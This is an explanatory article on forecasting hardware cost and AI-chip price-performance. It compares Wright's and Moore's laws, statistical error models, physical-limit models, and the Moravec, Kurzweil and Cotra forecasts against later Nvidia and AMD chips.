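A forecast built from wafer prices, yields and margins depends on accurate estimates of each. A simpler approach is to extrapolate a product's past costs with a formula, without modeling the causes. One common formula relates cost to time and another to the amount produced, so they give different predictions of how a boom in AI spending would affect chip prices. Researchers have tested both on thousands of forecasts for dozens of products.

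### The two rules

The generalised form of Moore's law states that the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = B × e^(−m × t)

Here t is time in years, B sets the starting level and m is the rate of decline. The rule can apply to any product.

Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, relates cost to cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. Theodore Wright proposed it for aircraft in 1936. If x is cumulative production,

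cost = B × x^(−w)

Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). With w = 0.32, for example, every doubling makes a unit 20% cheaper.

Suppose that cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x = A × e^(g × t). Wright's law then becomes

cost = B × A^(−w) × e^(−w × g × t)

which is the generalised Moore's law with m = w × g. Sahal pointed this out in 1979. As long as production keeps growing at a steady rate, the two rules fit the past equally well and give the same forecast.

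Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts once the growth rate of production changes. Suppose annual production has been doubling every year and each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by 20%. Both rules then predict that the cost falls 20% a year. If annual production stops growing, the next three doublings of cumulative production take two, four and eight years. After those 14 years, the cost is 49% lower under Wright's law and 96% lower under Moore's law. If production growth speeds up instead, Wright's law predicts the faster decline.

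Wright's law gives the cost at a certain level of production, so forecasting the cost in a certain year means forecasting production too.

### Hindcasts for 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including chemicals, beer and computer memory. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a rule only to data from before a chosen past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened later. Each cost series covered 10 to 39 years.

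Besides the two main rules, the team tested Wright's law with a one-year lag and Goddard's rule, in which cost depends on annual production and so reflects economies of scale. Of the remaining two rules, one combined annual and cumulative production, and the other, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. Nordhaus's rule fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the team dropped it from the comparison. When time and cumulative production rise together, a regression can't reliably separate their effects.

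The other five rules produced 37,745 errors, each the logarithm of the actual cost divided by the forecast. The team found that the square root of the error's size grew roughly in a straight line:

√|error| = a + b × years ahead

For every rule, a was between 0.16 and 0.19, and b was between 0.024 and 0.028. With base-10 logarithms, the midpoints of these ranges give a typical error of a factor of 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and 3 after twenty.

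Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate, and the gap between them at long horizons was only borderline statistically significant. Goddard's rule did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains some information that annual production lacks. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so how erratic a product's costs have been matters much more than which of the better rules a forecaster picks.

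### How the error grows with the horizon

To put a range around a forecast, a forecaster needs to know how large its errors should be for that particular product. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + average yearly change + random shock

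Nagy and colleagues used the usual method, which fits a straight trend line and assumes that costs return to it after a shock. A random walk model treats the shock as permanent. After the rise in memory prices in 2026, for example, a trend line would predict a return to the old path, while a random walk would predict a decline from the higher price at the old rate. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons.

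If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate, and the second comes from having estimated the wrong slope. Ten years ahead, the first term is 10. The second is 20 for a forecaster with five yearly changes and 3.3 for one with thirty. With a short history, most of the expected squared error therefore comes from the slope.

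Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. From six years of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because a year with an unusually fast fall in cost tended to precede another. They added a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries over into the next year's change:

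squared error = K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well. The cost series suggest a lower value, around 0.25, so the higher value may also compensate for something the model leaves out, such as slow changes in the trend.

The formula may be too favourable to forecasters, for two reasons. First, the selection used each technology's whole history and so removed cases such as nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time could not have known to leave these out. Second, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years. But in a 2021 test on six energy technologies, described in the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), costs fell faster than both experts and statistical rules had forecast.

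Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. For a technology whose cost fell at a logarithmic rate of m per year, K averaged about 0.02 + 0.76m. This formula gives a rough estimate of K for a product whose own history is too short to measure it.

### Experience curves with error bars

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) extended the method to Wright's law and tested it on 51 technologies. The Wright's law forecasts used actual future production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, they were only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts, and the difference appeared mostly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare.

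Their error formula explains why. For independent shocks it is

σ² × [τ + (τ²/m) × F² / (P² + V)]

where σ is the size of the shocks that Wright's law leaves unexplained, F is the future growth rate of cumulative production, P is its past growth rate and V is the variance of that past growth. If production has grown steadily and continues to do so, F equals P and V is zero, and the formula becomes the same as the one for Moore's law.

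Large swings in past production make V larger and the forecast more accurate, because they make it easier to estimate how cost responds to experience. But cumulative production rarely swings much, since adding up many years of output smooths it. If cumulative production grows twice as fast in future as it did before, the part of the squared error that comes from the slope is four times as large. Forecasts from Wright's law are therefore least certain during a boom, which is also when they differ most from those of Moore's law.

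### Transistors, memory and hard disks

Computer hardware makes up a small part of these datasets but had some of the fastest cost declines. The table converts estimates by Lafond and colleagues into percentages and adds solar panels for comparison. The last two columns give, for each rule, the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost that the rule does not explain.

| Product | Years of data | Fall in cost per year | Growth in cumulative production per year | Fall in cost per doubling | Unexplained by Moore's law | Unexplained by Wright's law |
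|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 79% | 44% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| DRAM | 37 | 36% | 89% | 38% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Hard disks | 19 | 45% | 84% | 47% | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Laser diodes | 12 | 25% | 128% | 17% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Solar panels | 41 | 11% | 37% | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Neither rule is clearly better. Wright's law fits transistors slightly better, and Moore's law does better on hard disks and laser diodes. DRAM prices, which swing with shortages and gluts, are much less predictable than transistor prices. With θ = 0.63 and all years of data, the standard error of a ten-year forecast is a factor of 3.2 for transistors and 6.3 for DRAM.

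The transistor series seems to end around 2005, before the decline in transistor costs slowed after 28 nm, so the slowdown provides a test outside the original data. In 2012, a forecaster using the series would have expected transistors to become about 400 times cheaper by 2024, with a 95% range from about 30 to 5,000 times. Rough estimates from wafer prices suggest that the cost per transistor in Nvidia's chips fell by only 40%, or a factor of 1.7. The two figures cover different kinds of chips, so the comparison is imprecise, but the outcome is more than four standard errors from the forecast.

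Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, and their hindcasts include several breaks. They argue that these have not been large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is fair as an average over 53 technologies, but the error range for transistors was still far too narrow. The formula does not account for power limits, costlier lithography or the approach of atomic dimensions, all of which were known problems by 2012.

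Memory may be another exception. DRAM contract prices are expected to nearly triple in 2026, a departure from their usual decline that is 3.6 times DRAM's typical yearly shock. Annual average prices will rise less.

Transistor counts on processors have been easier to forecast than transistor prices. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* reports that Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. All the actual counts fell within their prediction intervals. However, four years is a short test for such a long-running trend, and wide enough intervals would contain the actual counts even if the central forecast were poor.

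### Whether production causes costs to fall

A good forecasting record does not establish that making more of a product lowers its cost. Whether it does matters for AI chips because, if so, a surge in demand should make later chips cheaper than they would otherwise have been.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) describe three obstacles to answering the question in their title, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* First, lower prices increase demand, so a fall in cost can cause a rise in production instead of the reverse. Second, costs can fall for reasons unrelated to the product's own history, such as discoveries in other industries. Third, including time in the regression to account for those other causes gives unstable results when experience and time rise together closely, as they usually do. They cite a simulation by Thompson in which cost depended only on time and random disturbances.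 A standard regression still found that experience lowered costs, as long as demand responded to price.

American production in the Second World War avoids much of this problem. The government ordered tanks and aircraft largely according to military need rather than cost, and output rose steeply and then fell. The data include unit costs for more than 500 products, price indexes for ten categories of military contract, and 152 monthly series on labour productivity. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and later dropped sharply, but the labour needed per vehicle kept falling as cumulative production rose.

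Across the datasets, experience and a general time trend each explained about half of the average fall in cost. The version published in the *Journal of Economic History*, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), finds roughly similar proportions. This is good evidence that demand can lower costs, though the effect varied greatly between products. The data can't separate what workers learned on the job from other factors that increase with production, such as research.

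Applying an even split to AI chips would be a guess, because a chip designer replaces its product every year or two, whereas a wartime factory made much the same vehicle for years. Irwin and Klenow, whose work on DRAM the team cites, found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. They also found that firms learned a great deal from one another, even across borders, so an industry's total output may matter more than one company's.

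### A range for GPU price-performance in ten years

The error formula also works for price-performance, since a fall in cost and a rise in performance per dollar have the same size on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a forecaster has 15 yearly changes that show a doubling every 2.5 years. The central forecast for ten years is a 16-fold gain. The logarithmic growth rate is 0.28 per year, for which the relationship between speed and volatility gives K ≈ 0.23. With θ = 0.63, the standard error is

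0.23 × √29.8 ≈ 1.26

on the natural logarithmic scale, or a factor of 3.5 either way. The table compares this case with three others and assumes normally distributed errors.

| Data and assumptions | Central gain after 10 years | 80% range | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 yearly changes, doubling every 2.5 years | 16× | 3.2–80× | 1.4–190× |
| The same, but with independent shocks (θ = 0) | 16× | 4.8–53× | 2.5–100× |
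| 5 yearly changes, doubling every 2.5 years | 16× | 2–130× | 0.6–400× |
| 3 yearly changes, growth of 49% a year | 54× | 1.8–1,700× | 0.3–10,000× |

The 80% range in the first row corresponds to doubling times from 1.6 to 6 years. Doubling times of 1.7 and 4.4 years both fall within it, although they give ten-year forecasts that differ by a factor of 12. The last row uses the growth rate that Epoch AI estimates for AI chips from 2023 to 2025. It gives the most optimistic central forecast, but three years of data are very weak evidence about the next ten.

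These ranges could be too wide for GPUs. The volatility K comes from a fit across many industries, and a GPU series based on stable list prices might be smoother. Halving K narrows the first row's 80% range to 7–36×, but the little evidence available for AI chips does not support such a low value. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of purchased chips rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025, which implies K ≈ 0.31. The fit gives 0.32 for a technology improving that fast, although two yearly changes are too few to test the fit.

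The ranges could also be too narrow, as the range for the transistor forecast was. For example, the gains from shorter number formats are nearly used up, so a forecaster should put more weight on the lower half of the range than the formula does.

### An experience curve for AI chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* supplies the two rates needed to try Wright's law on AI chips. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, and performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the logarithms gives

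w = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 ≈ 0.435

and 2^(−0.435) ≈ 0.74, so the cost of compute appears to fall by 26% with each doubling of output. That looks plausible beside 23% for solar panels and 38% for DRAM.

But the two rates cover different periods, and 2023 fits the result badly. Epoch AI's quarterly table lists the dollars spent on each type of chip and its performance per dollar, and multiplying them gives the compute sold. The table below compares the actual gains in price-performance with the gains each rule predicts.

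| Period | Growth in compute sold | Gain in price-performance | Wright's law at 26% per doubling | Growth of 49% a year | Actual fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 6.1× | 1.03× | 2.2× | 1.5× | 1% |
| First quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 6.6× | 2.5× | 2.3× | 2.0× | 28% |
| Whole period | 40× | 2.5× | 5.0× | 3.0× | 16% |

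Output grew by similar factors in the first two periods, but price-performance rose by 3% in the first and about 150% in the second. Wright's law overestimated price-performance by a factor of 2.1 in the first period, and the time rule overestimated it by less. Wright's law came closer in the second period, when most spending moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over all twelve quarters, the time rule was again closer, but this is not an independent test because Epoch AI fitted the rule's 49% rate to the same quarters.

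The forecast for 2023 is still wrong when cumulative production is used instead of quarterly sales. Lafond and colleagues estimate a product's earlier output by dividing its first recorded production by its growth rate. For AI chips, this comes to about two and a half times the sales of the first quarter of 2023. On this estimate, cumulative output grew fivefold over the following year, and Wright's law predicts a twofold gain in price-performance. If the earlier output was three times as large as estimated, the predicted gain is still 44%.

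A better defence of Wright's law is that it concerns cost, while these figures are prices. Most spending in 2023 was on the H100, which was in short supply and sold at a high margin. Nvidia could have learned to make it more cheaply without charging less. Epoch AI also uses a single H100 price for each calendar year, so its data would not show price changes within a year.

Production experience might also take several years to affect a new design. Nvidia had already scheduled Blackwell for 2024 by October 2023, so the 2023 sales boom had little time to influence it. The jump in price-performance when Blackwell arrived is therefore weak evidence that the boom caused the improvement.

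Measuring output in compute creates a further problem. Compute sold is spending multiplied by performance per dollar, so better chips count as extra production. If buyers spent the same amount every year, compute sold would grow exactly as fast as price-performance, and the calculation would give a 50% fall in cost per doubling even if producers had learned nothing from production. Using the original growth rates but measuring output by inflation-adjusted spending changes the estimated fall from 26% to 41% per doubling. Counting chips would avoid the circularity but would treat an H100 and a much faster Blackwell GPU as the same product.

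The 26% figure is therefore too uncertain to treat as an established learning rate, but it can show how much a forecast depends on the choice of rule. Epoch AI reports some signs that growth in compute sold is slowing further, although they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. If growth slowed from 2.5 to 1.5 times a year and stayed there for ten years, the time rule would still give a 54-fold gain in price-performance, while Wright's law would give about a 6-fold gain. If half of the past improvement came from experience and half from time, as in wartime production, the gain would be about 18-fold.

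## Forecasts from physical limits and from long-run curves

Statistical rules like these assume that a product will keep improving at roughly its past rate. Forecasts from physical limits contradict that assumption, because they calculate how small a transistor can get and therefore when progress must stop. Forecasts from long-run curves apply the assumption to computing as a whole. They extend a curve that begins around 1900, on the grounds that computing has kept getting cheaper through several changes of technology and will do so again when silicon reaches its limits.

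### Epoch AI's limit model

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a limit model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* describes its two parts. The performance model relates a GPU's speed to its features. Converted from logarithms, it is

FLOP/s ≈ 1.17 × 10^10 × cores^0.92 × (process size in nm)^−0.40

A core here is one of the GPU's simple arithmetic units, and speed is peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic without the matrix units that Nvidia calls tensor cores. Doubling the cores makes the GPU 1.9 times as fast, and halving the process size makes it 1.3 times as fast. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 21 candidate features and kept these two because the others added little accuracy.

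The feature model extends the trend in each feature until it reaches a limit. In the data, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. The model draws the minimum process size at random, with a median of 1.5 nm and almost no chance of a value below 0.7 nm, the channel width of a prototype transistor from 2020. Once process size reaches that minimum, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. The model also draws the minimum number of transistors per core at random, with a median of about 1.35 million. The lowest number in the data was 600,000.

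Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times for the fastest GPUs. The median run reached the size limit in 2030 and the core limit in 2033. They forecast a plateau beginning between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Their conversion of this ceiling to price-performance seems to contain a mistake. They give 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar over three years of use, but that is the total number of operations one such GPU would perform. At $10,000 per GPU, the ceiling is 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP per dollar, so the published figure is too high by a factor of 10,000.

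### The 32-bit speeds of Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

The plateau is not due yet, but three later designs provide a test of the equation and the trend. The table gives speeds in trillions of FLOP/s. The ratings come from Nvidia, and the first two core counts come from HMC-Tech's *All NVIDIA Server GPUs*. The count for Rubin assumes that each of its 224 processing blocks has 128 cores, as in the two earlier designs.

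| | Hopper (2022) | Blackwell (2024) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 16,896 | 18,944 | 28,672 |
| Process label (nm) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Speed from the equation | 51 | 57 | 94 |
| Rated 32-bit speed | 67 | 80 | 130 |
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rated speed per die | 67 | 40 | 65 |

The equation underestimates speeds by 23–29%. A core completes at most two operations per clock cycle, so its results imply clock speeds of 1.5 to 1.6 GHz, but these chips run at 2.0 to 2.3 GHz. Leaving out clock speed therefore accounts for the whole error.

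Rubin, at 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, has passed the lower end of the forecast range. But from Hopper to Rubin, 32-bit speed took about four years to double, compared with 2.7 years in the model's trend for the fastest GPUs, and speed per die did not rise.

This slowdown came from Nvidia's design choices, not physical limits. Rubin has 11.7 million transistors per core, nearly nine times the model's median limit of 1.35 million, because Nvidia uses most of them for other things, such as matrix units. At that limit, Rubin's 336 billion transistors would be enough for about 249,000 cores. The equation then gives 6.8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, although the model has no separate term for heat and such a chip might be impossible to cool. Standard 32-bit speed could therefore level off when the model predicts, but because AI developers don't need more of it rather than because chips have reached a physical limit.

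### Extra dies and matrix units

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu assumed that GPUs would stay roughly the same size. Putting two dies in one package breaks that assumption and can double a GPU's speed, but it does little for price-performance because it also roughly doubles the silicon in each GPU. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu made the same point about larger chips.

Matrix units are a more serious omission because they do neural network arithmetic much faster than standard cores. Nvidia rates Rubin's matrix units at 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s in TF32, twice the top of the forecast range, although TF32 is not true 32-bit arithmetic. Rubin can also emulate 32-bit matrix multiplication on these units at up to 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is three times the speed of its standard cores but within the forecast range.

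The model excludes matrix units by definition, so none of this refutes it. It would be evidence against the model if a GPU's standard cores exceeded 10^15 FLOP/s, or if the standard cores in new GPUs kept getting faster well after 2035. But the exclusion makes the model a poor guide to AI hardware, which was foreseeable because Nvidia had been selling GPUs with matrix units since 2017.

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu derived their 0.7 nm size limit from physical dimensions but applied it to process labels, which no longer measure any part of the transistor. They found that the labels had closely tracked the transistor's smallest part in the past. That relationship won't last if imec's plan for a "0.3 nm" process in 2038 goes ahead, because the label would then fall below the limit without any part of the transistor having to be that small.

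The model also leaves out stacked transistors. In 2023 Asterisk estimated that stacking and advanced packaging could raise transistor density at least tenfold by 2030, and that specialised chips could bring a further speedup of up to tenfold. The density estimate looks too high so far, since Rubin has only 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell on the same number of dies.

### What $1,000 would buy

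The best-known forecasts from long-run curves come from the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec plotted the computing speed that $1,000 had bought since 1900, from mechanical calculators to microprocessors. That speed doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) in the 2020s.

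Moravec had made a much lower forecast in the mid-1980s. He expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2020 or 2030, according to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

Kurzweil's forecasts were higher. In 1999 he predicted that a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 in 2019 money) would perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2019. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) forecast that $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain in 2023. *What does being on track for the predicted technological singularity mean* gives that capacity as 10^16 calculations per second.

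The table compares these forecasts with good-value graphics cards of the time, AMD's Radeon VII ($699) for 2019 and RX 7600 ($270) for 2023. It counts one instruction or calculation as one 32-bit FLOP and gives speeds per $1,000 in dollars of the year compared.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Target date | Forecast (FLOP/s) | Outcome (FLOP/s) | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s | Moravec | 2020–30 | 3.6 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^13 in 2023 | 0.005 |
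| 1998 | Moravec | 2020s | 5 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^13 in 2023 | 0.7 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | 2019 | 3.3 × 10^15 | 1.9 × 10^13 in 2019 | 170 |
| 2001 | Kurzweil | 2023 | 6 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^13 in 2023 | 73 |

Moravec's 1998 forecast was accurate, while Kurzweil's were far too high. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a blog post, estimates that his forecast for that year was about 1,000 times too high, but it uses an iMac Pro, which is poor value for raw speed. Using shorter number formats narrows the gap more. In 2023, a $1,600 Nvidia RTX 4090 could perform about 660 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes his forecast for that year too high by a factor of 14. If price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, his 2023 forecast would come true about 15 years late in 32-bit arithmetic and ten years late in 8-bit.

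Moravec's forecast succeeds only if graphics cards count. He distinguished general-purpose computers from special-purpose ones, rating the chess machine Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for general use. A 16-core desktop processor running at 5 GHz and completing three instructions per cycle on each core reaches 240,000 MIPS, about 1/400 of his figure. This may explain why he became more pessimistic. According to Grace (2015), who studied hardware prices at the research group AI Impacts, Moravec wrote in 2009 that a home computer had reached only 10,000 MIPS and would need another 20 or 30 years. Grace found in 2015 that prices were still close to his original curve.

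Kurzweil's overall record is harder to judge than the speed-per-dollar forecast, which gives a number and a date. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he rated 89 of his 108 predictions from the 1999 book "entirely correct" by the end of 2009, but calls any scoring of them contentious.

### The brain-equivalence assumption

Moravec and Kurzweil both expected that in the 2020s $1,000 would buy hardware equivalent to a human brain. Their hardware forecasts differed by a factor of about 100 mainly because they disagreed about how much computation a brain performs.

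Moravec started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10^9 instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10^14. In the 1980s he had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10^13.

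Kurzweil's figure is close to the product of 86 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 signals per second, which is 1.7 × 10^16. An effective rate of 10 signals per second would make the result 20 times lower. Estimates for simulating the brain in detail are far higher. Grace cites three from Sandberg and Bostrom, of 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail. At one doubling every 2.5 years, going from 10^14 to 10^18 would take 33 years, which is longer than most of the errors in the hardware forecasts covered so far.

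Even a correct estimate would not be enough to predict when machines will match human abilities. By 2004, as Moravec noted, a university had built a $6 million cluster that ran at over 10^13 operations per second, his earlier figure for the brain, yet it fell far short of human intelligence. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" in his 2005 book, according to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. The forecast date also depends on the price threshold. Moravec's threshold was $1,000 for hardware that matches the brain, while Grace expected someone to build it once it cost $1 million, which brings the date forward by more than a decade.

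### Super-exponential growth

Kurzweil's forecasts were so high partly because he expected the doubling time of price-performance to keep shrinking. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he put it at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years until 1966 and one year by the time of writing. His later milestones continue the pattern, as listed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2004) on the blog A Little Ludwig Goes a Long Way. He expected the capacity of one brain to cost $1,000 in 2023 and one cent in 2037, and that of the whole human race to cost $1,000 in 2049 and one cent in 2059. If the human race counts as ten billion brains, each step is a 100,000-fold gain. The steps take 14, 12 and 10 years, so the doubling time falls from 0.84 to 0.6 years.

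*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same argument to the present decade. Its author fitted a curve to Kurzweil's plot and got a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, shrinking every year. On that curve, compute becomes roughly 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with about 10 times on a plain exponential. The author argues that each technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If so, a trend fitted to GPUs alone would capture the late, slow part of one technology and miss the next one. Moravec's forecast from the 1980s, which was about 200 times too low, supports this argument.

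More recent data, however, suggest that growth was slowing down. A former chip designer replied to the post that price-performance had taken six years from 1997 to rise 100-fold, then nine years to do so again, then 11. Those intervals correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. The post's claim that the old trend had continued to 2023 also conflicts with Kurzweil's forecast for that year, which was far above the RX 7600 that the author added to the plot. The gap is easy to miss because the chart covers more than 15 orders of magnitude.

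Performance per dollar of AI chips rose 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The plain exponential predicts the same gain for that period, while the super-exponential curve predicts an 8- to 10-fold gain. Cheap graphics cards, the post's own measure, improved less than either curve predicts. AMD's RX 9060 XT, which went on sale in June 2025 for $299, offers only 8% more 32-bit speed per dollar than the RX 7600 did two years earlier. The rise in memory prices in 2026 makes a sudden recovery less likely. For AI chips to reach a 1,000-fold gain by 2030, their price-performance would have to double about every six months from the end of 2025.

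The author replied to critics that prices can fall even if chips stop improving. That is true, but sellers can give up their profit margin only once. Nvidia's estimated gross margin on a B200 is 82%, so selling it at cost would improve price-performance by a factor of 5.5.

Physics does not clearly rule out a 1,000-fold gain in efficiency. One critic of the post estimated that erasing a bit reliably takes at least 100 times the thermal energy kT, or about 4 × 10^-19 joules at room temperature. Blackwell uses roughly 4 × 10^-13 joules per 16-bit operation, enough to erase about a million bits. If an operation needs to erase only about a thousand bits, efficiency could still improve 1,000-fold, but no known technology could achieve that by 2030.

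### Why the two methods tend to err in opposite directions

Forecasts from limits have often been too pessimistic. Moravec recalls that in the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers warned that miniaturisation was nearly over. They were right about many of the obstacles, but chipmakers found ways round them, some of which had existed in research laboratories for years. In 1996 a new round of articles predicted that the industry had about another decade of progress left. Clock speeds did stall on roughly that schedule, but transistors kept shrinking. A limit argument can be sound for the quantity it covers and still fail as a forecast of computing as a whole, because it includes only the ways forward that its author knows about.

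Extrapolating a long-run curve allows for improvements that are still unknown, but it assumes they will arrive on time, and there is little evidence that they will. Kurzweil's curve covers five technologies (electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits), so it contains only four replacements, the last in the 1960s. In 1998 Moravec expected quantum-interference devices to be ready when ordinary transistors reached their limits, but they still aren't ready.

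The errors do not always go in these directions. Moravec's forecast from the 1980s used a long-run curve and was far too low, while the trend in Epoch AI's limit model has so far been too high for standard 32-bit speed. The direction of the error depends on whether progress sped up or slowed down after the forecaster's data ended, and on whether new designs improved the quantity being forecast.

A model based on physical limits is more useful than a long-run curve for forecasting to the mid-2030s, because it shows how much improvement has to come from something other than smaller transistors. A forecaster can then estimate the gains from stacking, specialised circuits and lower margins separately. The long-run curve is a reason to assign some probability to a technology not on that list, but four past replacements of one technology by another are too few to predict when the next will come.

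## GPU price assumptions of 2020 scored against Hopper and Blackwell

Physical limits and century-long curves are poor guides to the next five years of hardware prices, so people who forecast AI from computing power have mostly relied on recent GPU prices. The best-known assumption of this kind comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, who forecast computing prices in 2020 for her model of when transformative AI would arrive. Nvidia has since sold two new generations of data-centre GPU, Hopper and Blackwell. By 2025 a large buyer got about ten times as much computation per dollar as Cotra had forecast, almost entirely because her starting estimate of computation per dollar was too low, while her growth rate was much closer.

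### The forecasts

AI Impacts' *recent trend in the cost of computing*, with data to 2017, found that the cheapest 32-bit hardware was getting ten times cheaper every 10 to 16 years, compared with every four years over the previous quarter century. Epoch AI lists three doubling times for GPU price-performance that Asya Bergal, also of AI Impacts, estimated in 2019: 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years for 16-bit, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Over ten years these rates give gains of 5, 10 and 47 times, so the estimate depended mostly on the choice of operation. The fastest rate was also the least certain, since it came from only nine data points.

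In 2022 Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that 32-bit price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). The doubling time was 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month and 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used. Epoch AI suspected that the 2.07-year figure was lower because researchers had moved to better GPUs over time, and it considered about 2.5 years the best description. It did not present this as a forecast, but the figure closely matched Cotra's assumption and made it look well supported.

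In the same year, the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* converts the answers of about 30 of them into the units of Cotra's model. Cotra revised her forecast in August 2022.

| Year | Forecaster | Basis | FLOP per dollar | Doubling time |
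|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI Impacts | Cheapest hardware, 32-bit | | 3.0–4.8 years |
| 2019 | Bergal | 32-bit | | 4.4 years |
| 2019 | Bergal | 16-bit, two variants | | 3.0 and 1.8 years |
| 2020 | Cotra | Rented V100 | 4 × 10^17 in 2025 | 2.5 years |
| 2022 | Epoch AI | 470 GPUs, 32-bit | | 2.46 years |
| 2022 | Cotra, revised | A100 at a large buyer's price | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 2.5 years |
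| 2022 | XPT superforecasters | Retail price | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 | 4.1 years |

The superforecasters' 90% ranges were 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 for 2024 and 2.6 to 7.5 years for the doubling time.

### How Cotra arrived at 2.5 years

Cotra chose a rate between two past trends. Price-performance had doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s, but only every three to four years from 2008 to 2018. She thought the recent trend was more informative because it probably reflected diminishing returns in chipmaking, but she also gave weight to the faster trend because it had lasted much longer and had continued through changes of technology.

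She also listed the improvements she could foresee over about 20 years, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises:

- more efficient transistors: 3 times
- chips designed for deep learning: 6 times
- chipmakers spreading research costs over longer periods as progress slows: 2 times
- buyers using each chip for longer, for the same reason: 2 times
- economies of scale, specialisation and further optimisation: 2 times

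Together these give

3 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144

A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years. The model assumes a doubling every 2.5 years, which gives a 256-fold gain over the same period, or 1.8 times as much. Cotra thought that unforeseen improvements and new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, would probably add to the list, which could justify the faster rate. In the model, progress levels off after about six orders of magnitude.

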